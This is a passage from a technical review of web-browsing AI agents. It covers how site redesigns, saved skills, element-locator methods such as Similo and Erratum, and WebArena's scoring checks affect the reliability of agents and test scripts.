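| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on version 1 raised the model's score there by one percentage point but lowered its score on version 5 by nine points, leaving the untrained model with almost twice the score on version 5. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, because after training on version 5 the model did better there than on version 1. The model overfitted to the version it was trained on, even though it stored no selectors. A model trained only on version 1 has never had to close a pop-up advertisement, for example.

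Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents fail more often when more has changed. The figures for Qwen-3 4B fit this fairly well, but each goal counts for about one percentage point, so the small drops between neighbouring versions could be chance. Llama-3.1 8B, another open model, followed the pattern less closely. After training on version 1, it scored 18.1% on that version, 17.8% on version 4 and 7.1% on version 5.

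After training on five versions, Qwen-3 4B reached a 29.7% success rate on the sixth, which it had never seen. The variety of versions probably helped, but training on five also meant about five times as many recorded runs, and Ishmam and Marino found that success rose roughly in line with the number of runs. A cleaner test would compare 128 runs on one version with 128 runs spread over five.

### Copying clicks and copying plans

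Training on more versions did not help Qwen-3 4B when it learned only the teacher's actions. Its average score across the six versions was 20.4% without training, 19.5% after training on version 6 alone, and 18.5% after training on all six. Adding the teacher's reasoning to the six-version training raised the average to 27.4%, and also adding the teacher's plans and notes raised it to 37.7%.

Ishmam and Marino attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, which require planning and memory. Another reason may be that an action such as "click 1582" contains only a temporary number, while the reasoning beside it may say that the button adds the product to the cart. That reasoning still makes sense on a page where the button has a different number.

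They used the same difference to collect their training data. A language model drafted a plan for each goal, and a person corrected it using only one version of the site, leaving out anything specific to that version. For the coupon, the plan might be to find the coupon box, enter the code and check the total. Those steps would remain correct after most redesigns. The teacher then followed each plan on all six versions, choosing its own clicks, and succeeded on 757 of the 768 training tasks.

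A developer could use such plans to retrain an agent whenever a site changes, but the agent may then get worse at the old design. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on version 6 and then on version 1, the models became less successful on version 6. This matters if the agent also works on other sites that resemble the old design.

### Reading text and looking at screenshots

The form in which an agent receives the page also affects how much a redesign hurts it. When Ishmam and Marino gave an untrained model, Qwen-3 VL 8B, the pages as text in an accessibility tree, its success rate ranged from 19.4% on the worst version to 27.5% on the best, a spread of 8.1 points. When they gave the same model screenshots with marks drawn over the elements, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4%, a spread of 18.8 points.

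They suggest that a site's appearance changes more between periods than its HTML does, which would favour identifying elements by role and name over appearance. The difference was much smaller for another model, Gemma-3 12B, with spreads of 6.5 points for the accessibility tree and 7.4 for marked screenshots.

A small spread can reflect consistent failure rather than robustness. With unmarked screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B varied by only one point because it failed nearly every task on every version. People completed 97% of the tasks. All the models in these tests were small and open, and larger ones may cope better with a new design.

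### Saved skills on a changed site

Saved skills are another way an agent can come to depend on one version of a site. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues has 355 tasks on three systems: GitLab, for managing software projects; Magento, for managing a shop's products and orders; and WordPress, for publishing websites. For GitLab and Magento, they paired an old release with a much newer one. For WordPress, they kept the same content and changed the visual theme.

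They tested four methods, each of which learned its skills on the old version:

- Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) summarises successful runs as written workflows and adds relevant ones to the model's prompt.
- Agent Skill Induction (ASI) turns successful runs into Python functions, such as `search_product(name)`, which the agent can call as a single action.
- SkillWeaver explores the site, practises skills it has proposed itself, and saves them as functions that control Playwright.
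- Web Agents that Learn Tools (WALT) looks for functions that the site already offers and turns them into tools with defined inputs. Where it can, it replaces clicks with a web address or a direct request to the site.

The benchmark changes the sites in three ways. A contextual shift replaces the old version of a site with the new one. In a perceptual shift, a program alters fonts, spacing and button styles, removes or changes attributes, adds invented class names and swaps some tags for similar ones. In an execution shift, a pop-up covers the page once per task and blocks every click until the agent closes it.

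Chen and colleagues checked by hand that every task could still be completed under all six combinations. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over the three systems and three language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5):

| Condition | AWM | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50.07 | 53.65 | 35.13 | 46.82 |
| Old version, altered page | 43.35 | 48.80 | 28.75 | 43.53 |
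| Old version, pop-up | 22.45 | 24.43 | 15.63 | 25.46 |
| New version | 41.28 | 41.84 | 17.80 | 41.17 |
| New version, altered page | 37.65 | 33.19 | 13.85 | 32.74 |
| New version, pop-up | 16.90 | 15.79 | 9.71 | 19.09 |

ASI lost 4.9 points when the program altered the old pages and 11.8 when the new version replaced the old one. AWM lost 6.7 and 8.8 points in the same two tests, although its workflows are only text in a prompt and an agent using them chooses every element afresh. Something other than stored selectors must therefore explain most of AWM's losses.

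### How much the skills can explain

The agents also called their skills too rarely for broken skills to explain the whole drop in success. On the new version, ASI made about 10 skill calls per 100 tasks, 13.5% of which failed. That is one or two failed calls per 100 tasks, but ASI completed almost 12 fewer tasks per 100 than on the old version. It had made 18 calls per 100 tasks on the old version, so some of the loss might come from useful skills it no longer called.

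Failed skills could explain more of the loss on the altered pages. There, ASI made 26 skill calls per 100 tasks, and about a quarter failed. That is six or seven failures, compared with about two on the unaltered pages, and the increase is similar in size to the fall in success. These counts are rough because they come from multiplying averages, and an agent can still finish a task after a skill fails.

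SkillWeaver is a better test of skill reuse because it averaged more than one skill call per task. Its success rate halved on the new version, although only 2% of its calls failed. The skills may have run without errors but done the wrong thing, or the agent may have made its mistakes between calls. Its results with Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that the skills weren't the main problem. With that model, it almost never called a skill but still completed 18.3% of tasks, slightly more than the 17.1% it completed with DeepSeek-V3.2, when it averaged nearly two calls per task.

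The effect of altered pages also depended on the model. With GPT-5 mini, altering the old pages barely changed ASI's success rate (52.79% before, 53.02% after), but altering the new pages reduced it from 42.83% to 34.32%.

Pop-ups did the most harm to all four methods, and no locator can prevent that, because an agent may identify the right button and still be unable to click it.

To measure the effect of selectors alone, researchers could save the same skills in two forms, one using CSS selectors and the other using role and name, and run both with the same agent. A third run without skills would show how much the redesign hurts the agent's performance anyway. Chen and colleagues instead ran each published method on its own software, so the differences between columns also reflect how each agent reads pages and chooses actions.

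### Three ways to fail on the same shop

The recorded runs help explain the averages. Chen and colleagues looked at Magento tasks that ASI, using GPT-5 mini, completed under the original conditions but failed after a change.

In one task, the agent had to add up the payments for the last five completed orders. On the old version, it opened the order list and gave the correct total after five steps. On the new version, it reported an outdated figure in its first action without looking for the relocated list. A person reading the answer might not notice the mistake.

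The failure was easier to see in a task about the newest pending order. On the original page, the agent used one skill to open the orders and another to filter them by status. On the altered page, the filtering skill tried to choose an option from what was now a table header. This caused an error, and the agent repeated the action until it ran out of steps. A locator that checked the element's role could have prevented the action, but it would still have had to find the right filter.

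In the third task, the agent had to find reviews containing the word "decent". A pop-up blocked the link to the reviews, and the agent noticed that something was wrong but never closed the pop-up. The temporary number the agent had been using for the search box then stopped working.

After an altered page or a pop-up, 35 of the 39 failed runs used up their steps. On the new version, only 6 of the 13 failed runs did, and the others ended early. A developer who counts only errors and time-outs would therefore miss many failures after a redesign.

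### Element numbers that expire after one action

The expired number in the review task is a common problem for ASI, whose skills often store the temporary numbers of elements. Here is an invented skill of this kind for the coupon:

```python
def redeem_coupon(code):
    fill("15", code)
    click("16")
```

When the agent made the recording, 15 was the coupon box and 16 was its "Apply" button. Suppose entering a code makes the cart update and show a new message. The "Apply" button might then become 17, and 16 might be a link that removes the kettle from the cart. The skill would click that link because it doesn't look at the page between its two actions.

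Hajimiri and colleagues give an example from an unchanged WebArena site. A customer wanted to change the delivery address of an order. The agent called a skill with the number 1381, which it had copied from an example in the skill's documentation, and the call failed with an error. An agent without skills went to the address book, added the new address and correctly reported that the site didn't allow changes to an existing order.

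ASI is supposed to test a new function before saving it. The agent repeats the original task, starting with the function, and ASI checks that the agent completes the task, that it calls the function, and that every call changes the page. But a function whose first click succeeds and second fails can still pass all three checks, because the first click changes the page and the agent can complete the rest of the task with ordinary clicks.

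With GPT-5.4-mini on the shopping site, 72% of new functions failed immediately when tested, but the agent recovered in 54% of those cases, so ASI could still save the function. That works out to about 17 of the 44 functions tested per run that ASI could save despite their failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was about 13 of 58.

Replacing the numbers with role lookups would remove one cause of failure, but the functions can be too specific in other ways. For example, one function for requesting refunds always enters the complaint that the product broke after three days, whatever the customer's reason.

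The skills also provided little benefit to offset these risks. Hajimiri and colleagues ran ASI and a plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash on 655 tasks. With a limit of ten steps per task, ASI completed 41.0% of the tasks and the plain agent completed 41.4%. ASI used about 107,000 tokens per task and the plain agent about 73,000, partly because ASI also has to write and test its functions. When the plain agent was allowed 15 steps and a program removed repeated text from the accessibility tree, it completed 44.8% of the tasks with about the same number of tokens as in its ten-step run.

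Skills may be more useful for repetitive work, such as BardeenAgent's lists, than for WebArena's more varied tasks. ASI also spends effort learning its skills while it works on the tasks. The comparison leaves out SkillWeaver and WALT, which learn their skills beforehand and can spread that effort over later tasks.

### Checking an action before taking it

Chen and colleagues propose leaving the saved skills alone and improving the agent's decisions about when to use them. Their method, Masked Prior-Guided Candidate Reranking (MPCR), has four stages at each step:

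1. The language model proposes two actions, either of which may be a skill.
2. A program checks the current page to see, for example, whether each action's target exists, is visible and enabled, and has nothing covering it.
3. The program scores each action.
4. The language model compares the two actions, using the scores and the results of the checks, and chooses one.

The score is a weighted sum:

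`s = λ₁R + λ₂P + λ₃E + λ₄X + λ₅U − λ₆Z`

R is the action's relevance to the task, P the progress it is likely to make, E its readiness, X whether it would reveal something useful, U how stable its target seems and Z its risk. The weights stay the same for every task. When there are only two candidates, the score eliminates neither, but it informs the model's choice and determines the action if the model can't choose.

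With ASI's skills and GPT-5 mini, MPCR raised average success over the six conditions from 37.90% to 41.26%. The largest gain, 6.6 points, came with pop-ups on the old version. The gain was 3.9 points on the unaltered old version but only 0.5 on the unaltered new version. So MPCR seems to improve the agent's decisions in general, but it does little for an agent facing an ordinary redesign.

In tests on Magento, taking the model's first proposal scored 32.7%. Letting the model choose between two proposals without any checks raised this to 37.0%, and adding the checks and scores raised it to 39.2%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from asking the model to compare its proposals. The checks mainly stopped it from calling unsuitable skills, reducing its calls from 68 to 24 per 100 tasks.

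The extra model call could explain the gain, since the version without checks makes as many calls as the full method and achieves most of the gain. Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation because success fell to 8.1% when a program chose between the two actions at random. But the random version doesn't make the extra call, so its result can't rule the explanation out.

Unlike a locator with a minimum score, MPCR always takes one of the two actions, even if both seem to be blocked.

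MPCR comes from a mathematical model of an agent that attempts K tasks in turn on a changing site and learns only from its most recent tasks. A longer memory gives it more evidence, but more of that evidence is out of date. Let V measure the total change in how the site responds and in the rewards for each action. If the agent keeps the best amount of history, its total shortfall against a policy suited to each task in turn is, with high probability, at most about

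`K^(2/3) · (V + 1)^(1/3)`

leaving out constants and logarithms. The shortfall per task shrinks towards zero as long as V grows more slowly than K. The best length of memory is proportional to (K / (V + 1))^(2/3), so if V + 1 is eight times as large, the agent should keep a quarter as much history. To choose that length, however, somebody has to know V in advance. The guarantee doesn't extend to MPCR, which checks the current page instead of estimating anything from past tasks.

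### Agents on disturbed pages

The only OpenAI and Anthropic models that Chen and colleagues tested were smaller ones, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it tested disturbances to a page, not complete redesigns. Its benchmark has 149 tasks on ten websites that an AI agent generated and people checked. Each task has several checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly, and the results below are the percentages of checkpoints passed.

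The agents received both screenshots and HTML. The researchers altered the HTML by splitting text, adding hidden and decoy elements, and changing attributes. They altered the appearance by resizing, rotating and moving elements. They also added pop-ups, made 35% of actions fail at random, and made some controls respond to a double click instead of a single one, with or without instructions on the page.

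| Disturbance | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| HTML | 49.9 | 49.6 | 51.5 |
| Random failures | 46.2 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| Appearance | 45.8 | 49.1 | 41.6 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Double click, with instructions | 31.3 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Double click, without instructions | 26.2 | 23.4 | 28.9 |

Disturbing the HTML did the least harm to all eight models, lowering their scores by four points on average. Many stored selectors would fail on pages with decoy elements and changed attributes, so agents that reread the page seem to have an advantage here. The screenshots may also have helped, because hidden elements don't appear in them.

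The ranking depends on how severe the researchers made each disturbance. They chose a moderate level for each, but there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a rotated button with that of a decoy element. Ten times as many decoys might have done more harm than the pop-ups.

Few real shops would make customers double-click a button, but this test separates finding an element from knowing how to use it. An agent could identify the right button every time and still fail if it clicked it only once. Even with instructions on the page, GPT-5.2 passed only about half as many checkpoints as usual, while the graduate students who took the same tests passed them all.

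## Do combined signals find the right element on changed and unfamiliar pages?

People who favour combining role, proximity and text claim that these signals let a program find an element again after its page changes. They also claim that the signals let it find a similar element on a site it has never visited. The two claims are easy to confuse.

Finding an element again after a page changes is easier than finding one on an unfamiliar site, because the program can save a description of the original, such as a coupon button's text, size and neighbours, and look for the closest match. On an unfamiliar site, it has only a purpose to work from, such as "submit the coupon". Most of the evidence is about finding elements again on changed pages.

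### Grouping elements that overlap on the screen

What a customer sees as one button is often several DOM elements, such as a link with two `<span>` elements inside it. A redesign may change one of them and leave the others alone. Nass, Alégroth and colleagues (2023), in *Robust web element identification for evolving applications by considering visual overlaps*, extended Similo to take advantage of this. Their version, VON Similo (for "visually overlapping nodes"), groups two elements if their rectangles on the screen, R₁ and R₂, satisfy

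`area(R₁ ∩ R₂) / area(R₁ ∪ R₂) > 0.85`

Suppose the coupon button measures 100 by 40 pixels and contains a `<span>` of 96 by 38. The ratio of their areas is 3,648 / 4,000, or 0.91, so VON Similo groups them. A `<span>` that fits tightly around the word "Apply", at 40 by 16 pixels, has a ratio of 0.16 and stays separate.

A group has a list of values for each property instead of a single value. VON Similo compares every value in the old group T with every value in the new group C and keeps the best result:

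`S(T, C) = Σ wᵢ · max sim(t, c)`, for all t in Tᵢ and c in Cᵢ

If the old group has the tags `a` and `span` and the new one has `span` and `button`, the tag counts as a full match because both lists contain `span`.

To test this, Nass and colleagues picked 442 elements by hand from old and new home pages of 33 popular websites. Adding the elements that overlapped with these gave 1,163 matching pairs, and the researchers added the same number of random pairs that didn't match. VON Similo classified 94.1% of the pairs correctly and Similo 82.3%. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures, 94.7% and 83.8%.)

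A script faces a harder task than this, because it may have to pick one element out of 800. Kluge and Stocco point out that VON Similo wrongly accepts about 3% of non-matching pairs, so its chance of rejecting all 799 wrong elements is practically zero. A script can avoid that problem by choosing the element with the highest score, but then researchers should measure how often that element is the right one.

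### How often the highest score is right

Kluge and Stocco measured this for the whole Similo family. They reused the earlier test sets, whose old and new pages were one to five years apart, and built a larger one. It has 10,376 pairs of elements from the home pages of 30 websites, with four months between versions.

They also tried two improvements. The first tunes Similo's weights and comparison methods automatically. The second, HybridSimilo, uses VON Similo to shortlist elements and Similo to choose among them. The table shows the percentage of elements each method found.

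| Method | 1–5 years apart, any overlapping element accepted | 1–5 years apart, exact element | Four months apart, exact element | Four months apart, exact element, old locators broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similo | 88.9 | 86.6 | 99.0 | 95.8 |
| VON Similo | 89.2 | 77.5 | 91.0 | 83.9 |
| Similo, tuned on the 1–5 year pages | 93.2 | 90.7 | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| HybridSimilo, tuned on the four-month pages | 92.1 | 88.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |

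VON Similo finds the right place on the screen about as often as Similo, but it finds the exact element much less often. It gives all the elements in a group the same score, so it picks one arbitrarily. This doesn't affect clicks, because clicking the text inside a button presses the button. But a script that tries to type a coupon code into the `<div>` around a text box will fail.

The four-month results look good partly because many elements had hardly changed. For 55% of the pairs, the old ID and XPaths all still worked. The full XPath had stopped working for 45%, and all the old locators had failed for 19%. The last column covers only that 19%, where a script needs another way to find the element.

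Elements are easier to find after short intervals, so a program can do better by updating its description of an element at every visit. Kluge and Stocco provide a library for Selenium that does this and warns the tester when a score is low. Their test starts every four-month step from the correct element, but in practice a wrong match would become the description for the next search. If each step had an independent 99% chance of success, Similo would still have the right element after three years (nine steps) in 91% of cases, only a little better than its 87% in a single three-year step.

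The tuning gives some support to the idea behind combined signals. On the four-month pages, it gave visible text a weight of 2.80, nearby text 1.45, position on the screen 1.20 and the tag 0.80. The full XPath got 0.10, and the class got 0. Two ordinary HTML attributes, `name` and `type`, got about as much weight as visible text. But the tuning is partly random, and on other pages it gave the class a weight of around 1.

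About half of the improvement from tuning carried over to the other set of pages. On elements with broken locators, weights tuned on the 1–5 year pages raised Similo's success from 95.8% to 97.3%, compared with 98.8% for the method tuned on the four-month pages. The two sets share many sites, so this doesn't test performance on new websites.

Kluge and Stocco report a success rate of around 82% for locators that use only the tag and the text, so the additional signals seem to help. But their pages are all home pages, which contain few tables or drop-down lists, and they didn't run any scripts. Researchers can do that with the locator breaks in *ReproBreak*, by Santos de Moura and colleagues, by putting a repaired locator into the original test and running that test on the version of the application where the old locator failed.

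### Asking a language model to choose

Comparing spelling can't show that "Help" and "Support" mean much the same thing. In *Improving web element localization by using a large language model*, Nass, Alégroth and Feldt (2023) therefore used VON Similo to rank the elements on the new page, then sent GPT-4 the ten best along with a description of the old element. They asked it for the number of the most similar candidate.

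Having GPT-4 choose from VON Similo's shortlist reduced the failures from 70 to 40 on 804 pairs of elements from 48 websites. GPT-4 found 40 elements that VON Similo had missed, but missed ten that VON Similo had found. The right element wasn't on the shortlist in 13 of VON Similo's 70 failures, so GPT-4 found 40 of the 57 it could have found. A shortlist of twenty would have included the right element in only five more cases.

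The researchers also asked GPT-4 to explain its choices in the 70 difficult cases. It matched "Get premium" with "Upgrade to premium" and "Try free for 30 days" with "Start your free trial". Comparing spelling might well miss these matches. It also matched "Log in" with "Sign up", because both concern accounts, and "Store Locator" with "Account", because it suggested that "Account" might have something to do with locations. The prompt did not allow it to answer that none of the ten candidates was right.

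Nass and colleagues found no pattern that distinguished GPT-4's explanations of correct choices from its explanations of incorrect ones, so the explanations did not help in deciding when to trust it. A model's explanation also may not reflect how it made the choice.

VON Similo took 29 milliseconds per element on its own. Adding GPT-4 raised that to nearly two seconds and cost 4.5 cents per element. Current models would probably make better choices for less money, but Kluge and Stocco's HybridSimilo was about as accurate without a language model. On almost the same elements, with any element that overlapped the target counted as correct, HybridSimilo found 95.5% and the GPT-4 method found 95.0%. The comparison somewhat favours HybridSimilo, because Kluge and Stocco had tuned it on those pages.

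### Matching the whole page at once

Similo looks for one element at a time and relies heavily on text. Erratum, the repair tool that Brisset and colleagues developed, does neither. It matches all the elements of the old page with those of the new page together, and by default it ignores the text on the page. It works in three steps:

1. It splits each element's tag and attributes into short pieces and compares them, giving more weight to rare pieces. Sharing the tag `div` counts for very little, but sharing an unusual class counts for a lot.
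2. It raises the similarity of two elements if their parents are similar, and that of the parents if their children are similar.
3. It searches for the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, using each element at most once. Trying every possible set would take too long, so it makes random changes and tends to keep those that raise the total.

In an example from the search engine DuckDuckGo, the old page has a link called "Plugins", and the new page has links called "Extensions" and "Newsletter". Erratum initially treats all three links as the same, but the parents of "Plugins" and "Extensions" have the same class, so it correctly matches "Plugins" to "Extensions".

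Brisset and colleagues compared Erratum with WATER, an older tool that looks for the most similar element with the same tag, mainly by comparing XPaths. They tested both tools on pages that a program had altered at random and on archived versions of real pages between a week and a year apart.

| Test | Tool | Right element | Wrong match | Missed match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pages, 49,305 elements | Erratum | 87.0% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
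| | WATER | 42.1% | 54.4% | 3.5% |
| Archived pages, 34,421 elements | Erratum | 78.3% | 8.9% | 12.8% |
| | WATER | 51.9% | 35.3% | 12.8% |

The figures for archived pages are estimates. The researchers checked a sample of 366 cases where the tools disagreed, and assumed that both were right whenever they chose the same element. If the tools sometimes made the same mistake, both success rates are too high. But in most of the cases where Erratum found no match, the experts who checked the results couldn't find one either, so many of its missed matches weren't failures.

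Changes to text had almost no effect on Erratum, so it should work well on a translated page. When the researchers tested one kind of change at a time, changes to the page's structure caused nearly all its errors. It would have difficulty with the redesigned cart, where the gift-card box and the coupon box contain the same tags and have no attributes. Without the text, Erratum has no good basis for choosing between them.

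Text and structure therefore seem to complement each other, but Kluge and Stocco left Erratum out of their comparison, and the two studies used different pages. Erratum takes longer than WATER to repair one locator because it has to match the whole page, but it is faster when a page has more than three locators to repair.

### Finding a control on an unfamiliar site

A program that visits a shop for the first time has no record of the coupon button to compare with. If it finds two buttons called "Apply", it must work out which text on the page explains each one. In the earlier weighted score, someone had already chosen the label "Coupon code" as the reference point.

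In *Contextual Associations Between Webpage Elements for Web Accessibility*, Rakesh and Wei (2026) investigate whether a program can learn these connections. They focus on screen reader users, who often hear a page's links as a list, without the surrounding text. From such a list, a user can't tell where a link called "Read more" leads. On one Google results page, a link called "Wikipedia" makes sense only to someone who can see the heading above it, "American Broadcasting Company".

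They plan to use 35 websites, from the most popular down to around the millionth. Three people will look at each page and click on the elements that help explain each link, button or form field. For each of these, a program then has to rank all the other elements on the page, which numbered between 500 and 1,900 in their pilot study. It succeeds if its top ten include at least one element that people marked.

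Two of the methods use fixed rules that rank elements by their distance from the control, measured on the screen or in the accessibility tree. The other four are neural networks that learn how to weight distance, size, role, font and other properties. None of these properties captures what the text means, so the study tests role and proximity much more than text.

The networks will train on some of the 35 sites and be tested on one they haven't seen, with each site serving as the test site in turn. Before collecting the data, Rakesh and Wei committed to counting a network as a meaningful improvement only if it beats the better of the fixed rules by at least ten percentage points. Setting the threshold in advance prevents them from choosing one that suits the results.

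The only results published so far are from the pilot, on five large sites. The distance rules succeeded for an average of 17% of controls when they measured distance on the screen and 20% when they measured it in the tree. The simplest of the four networks, which the main test will use, succeeded for 54%, and the best for 57%. One network did worse than both distance rules on Google's page.

The 34-point lead is far above the threshold, but it doesn't yet show that learned weights beat fixed proximity rules on unfamiliar sites. The networks were trained and tested on the same five sites, and the researchers had marked the connections themselves. A network could have learned where Wikipedia puts its headings, which wouldn't help it on a shop's website.

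The fixed rules also rank every element on the page, so ten neighbouring links can push a slightly more distant heading out of the top ten. A rule that considered only headings and labels might do much better. The low scores are also weak evidence about searching outward from a known label, because a program that already has the words "Coupon code" doesn't have to work out which text matters.

An earlier program by Kirinuki and colleagues comes closer to what an agent does. According to Nass and colleagues' study of GPT-4, it follows instructions such as "enter 'admin' in 'username'" without relying on attributes or the page's structure. On three open-source applications, it identified 94% of the elements but got every element right in only 68% of the tests, about what one would expect if each test had six steps and the mistakes were independent. Three applications are too few to show that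 the method works across the web.

### When names and roles are missing or misleading

Lists often cause trouble because a shop may have forty "Add to cart" buttons, all with the same role. The program has to connect each button with its product's name.

Icons are even harder to identify, because there may be no text to compare. Kluge and Stocco found that their methods often confused similar icons that had swapped places. If the cart's "Apply" button became a tick with no accessible name, the program could use only its role and the nearby label to identify it. A model that looks at a screenshot might recognise the tick, but a tick beside a gift-card field would look the same.

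Position can also count for too much. Kluge and Stocco give the example of a new "Sign up" button exactly where "Log in" used to be, which a program may choose despite its different text. The right element can also lose points for distance when a page adapts to a phone and moves each label from the left of its field to above it, even though nobody has redesigned the site. A program can compensate by saving separate descriptions for phones and computers.

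Identifying elements by role depends on developers using HTML and ARIA properly. Kluge and Stocco describe a case where a "Log in" button changes from a `<button>` to a `<span>` that looks the same. Unless the developer adds `role="button"`, a search for buttons will miss it. A developer can also put that role on the wrong element, such as a decorative box.

It isn't clear how common these problems are. Every year WebAIM, an organisation that promotes web accessibility, runs an automatic checker on the home pages of the top million websites. In February 2026 the checker found failures to meet the accessibility guidelines on 95.9% of these pages, with an average of 56.1 errors per page, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*. Ott's *this still not for everyone* gives the share of pages with failures in 2025 as 94.8%.

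Names and roles can still be useful on the 95.9% of pages with errors, because one error anywhere is enough for a page to count, and many errors have nothing to do with names. In *The WebAIM Million*, Gustafson lists the common errors as poor colour contrast, missing labels, empty buttons and missing descriptions of images. Poor contrast makes text hard to read but doesn't affect its name, whereas a missing label or an empty button can leave an agent with no name to search for.

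The average page in the 2026 test had 1,437 elements, according to Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report*. That works out to about four errors per hundred elements, though errors probably cluster on the controls an agent needs, since plain paragraphs don't need labels. The element count also rose 22.5% in a year, which gives a program more chances to pick the wrong element.

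There could also be more bad names than the checker detects. WebAIM warns that a page without detected errors isn't necessarily accessible. A program can easily detect that a button has no name, but it would have trouble detecting that a button called "Apply" deletes the coupon. The test also covers only home pages, whereas coupon fields are usually on cart pages.

### What a wrong match costs

Brisset and colleagues would always choose a missed match over a wrong one. But a program that acts only when a match is certain is useless, so a developer has to decide how many missed matches to accept to avoid one wrong match.

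Nass and colleagues report VON Similo's errors at several minimum scores, which makes a rough calculation possible. Let a missed match cost 1 and a wrong match cost k. If a program makes F wrong matches and M missed ones, the total cost is

`C = k · F + M`

The table applies this to 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs. The error counts follow from the paper's precision and recall, and the costs use unrounded values.

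| Minimum score | Wrong matches | Missed matches | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 5 | Cost if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 46.6 | 0.9 | 48 | 234 | 934 |
| 0.40 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 11 | 23 | 69 |
| 0.60 | about 0 | 52.5 | 53 | 53 | 53 |

A minimum of 0.40 gives the highest accuracy. It also does the least total harm when a wrong match is as bad as a missed one, or five times as bad. Once a wrong match is more than about 15 times as bad, 0.60 is the better choice, even though the program then misses over half of the right elements. On a real page, the wrong elements greatly outnumber the right one, which is a reason to set the minimum even higher.

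The same calculation can reverse the ranking of two methods. Similo without a minimum score always picked an element, and it picked the wrong one in 13.4% of cases on the 1–5 year pages. Erratum made 8.9% wrong matches and 12.8% missed ones on its archived pages. Erratum was right less often, but it would do less harm overall if a wrong match were more than about three times as bad as a missed one. A success rate therefore isn't enough to choose between them, though the tests used different pages and so don't show that Erratum is the better tool.

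The value of k depends on the task. In a software test, a missed match wastes a tester's time, and a wrong match wastes more because the test may fail several steps later. In an online shop, a wrong click could place an order that the customer can't cancel.

Published estimates of these costs call for some caution. Kluge and Stocco calculate that a company with 5,000 XPath locators and weekly releases would spend about $8.6 million a year on repairs. They seem to apply the breakage from a four-month interval to every weekly release. They also charge $133 for each broken locator, but that figure appears to be the cost of repairing a whole test suite for one release.

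Nass and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4 would reduce the cost of maintaining one test from $183 to $105 per release, for about $2 in model fees. But that fee covers only one run with 47 lookups, so a test that ran every night would use up the saving in a little over five weeks.

As with the coupon script earlier, it would be cheaper to call the model only when the best score is below the minimum. But GPT-4 failed on 5% of all the elements in that study, and it would presumably fail more often on those with low scores. Because it always had to pick one of the ten candidates, each failure was a wrong match. Passing difficult cases to a model is therefore much safer if the model can answer that none of the candidates is right.

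## Should a reward inspect page elements?

If the program that scores an agent reads the wrong element, the only result is a wrong score. Developers use these scores to compare agents and, as rewards, to train them, often without looking at the runs. This makes the error easier to miss than an agent pressing the wrong button for a customer, when somebody may notice that the total is wrong.

The fourth solution to the selector problem is to score the site's stored state, such as the shop's record of the order, instead of the page. This is usually the best choice when the evaluators control the site. They can rarely see the records of other people's live websites, so there they have to rely on page elements, web addresses or a language model's judgment.

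### How a checker reads the page

In WebArena, the check that depends most on selectors is called `program_html`. It specifies a web address, a locator and the text that the element has to contain. An invented check for the coupon task might look like this, slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "url": "http://shop.example/cart",
  "locator": "document.querySelector('#cart > div:nth-child(3)').outerText",
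  "required_contents": { "must_include": ["SAVE10"] }
}
```

On the original cart, the third box shows "SAVE10 applied" after a successful run, and the check passes. After the gift-card redesign, the stale selector makes the check read the wrong box and fail an agent that redeems the coupon correctly. The check may also pass an agent that types the code into the gift-card field, because the shop might respond with "SAVE10 is not a valid gift card", which contains the required text.

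A better selector would fix this but not the loose text comparison. Even on the original cart, the message "SAVE10 has expired" would pass.

Selectors keep working on WebArena's websites because the sites don't change, but researchers who test agents on several versions of a site need a check that works on all of them. Scoring the agent's answers, as Ishmam and Marino do, has this advantage.

### Reading the shop's records

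An invented check on the shop's database could be this short:

```python
cart = db.carts.get(customer="test-user")
passed = cart.coupon_code == "SAVE10" and cart.discount > 0
```

The customer wanted the shop to reduce the price, and the record shows directly whether it did. The result is the same whether the coupon box is third or fourth, whether the agent pressed "Apply" or the Enter key, and whether or not the agent claims to have succeeded.

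WebArena Verified, the revision of WebArena, moves in this direction. *WebArena Verified* describes how researchers audited all 812 tasks, repaired checks that didn't fit their tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and added checks of the backend (the site's server and database) for tasks that change something. ServiceNow's documentation, *WebArena-Verified*, describes two kinds of evidence. One is a structured answer in which the agent states what kind of operation it performed, whether it succeeded and what data it found. The other is a recording of the traffic between the browser and the server.

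For the coupon, the recording might show that the browser sent `SAVE10` to `/cart/coupon` and that the server returned status 200, the usual code for a request handled normally. The checker needs no DOM selectors, so the site's owner can rearrange the page without breaking it. It also doesn't need the website to be running, so researchers can rescore old runs after correcting a mistake in the checker.

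Network traffic is less direct evidence than the database. A shop can return status 200 along with a message that the coupon has expired, and ServiceNow lists only the request's address, type and status among the details its evaluator uses. The check also depends on the request's address and format, so if the developers renamed `/cart/coupon`, the check would fail much as a stale selector does. Such changes may be rarer than changes to a page's layout, but none of the studies of selector breakage measured them.

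The structured answer also catches some false successes. In ServiceNow's example, an agent has to retrieve some data but only opens the page that contains it. The original WebArena check passed this run because it tested only which page the agent reached. The new check fails it because the agent reported a navigation task instead of a retrieval task.

For the one agent tested in the paper, these changes reduced false negatives (successful runs that the checker marked as failures) by about 11%. That figure covers all the revisions, including clearer instructions and better comparison of answers, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from no longer inspecting page elements.

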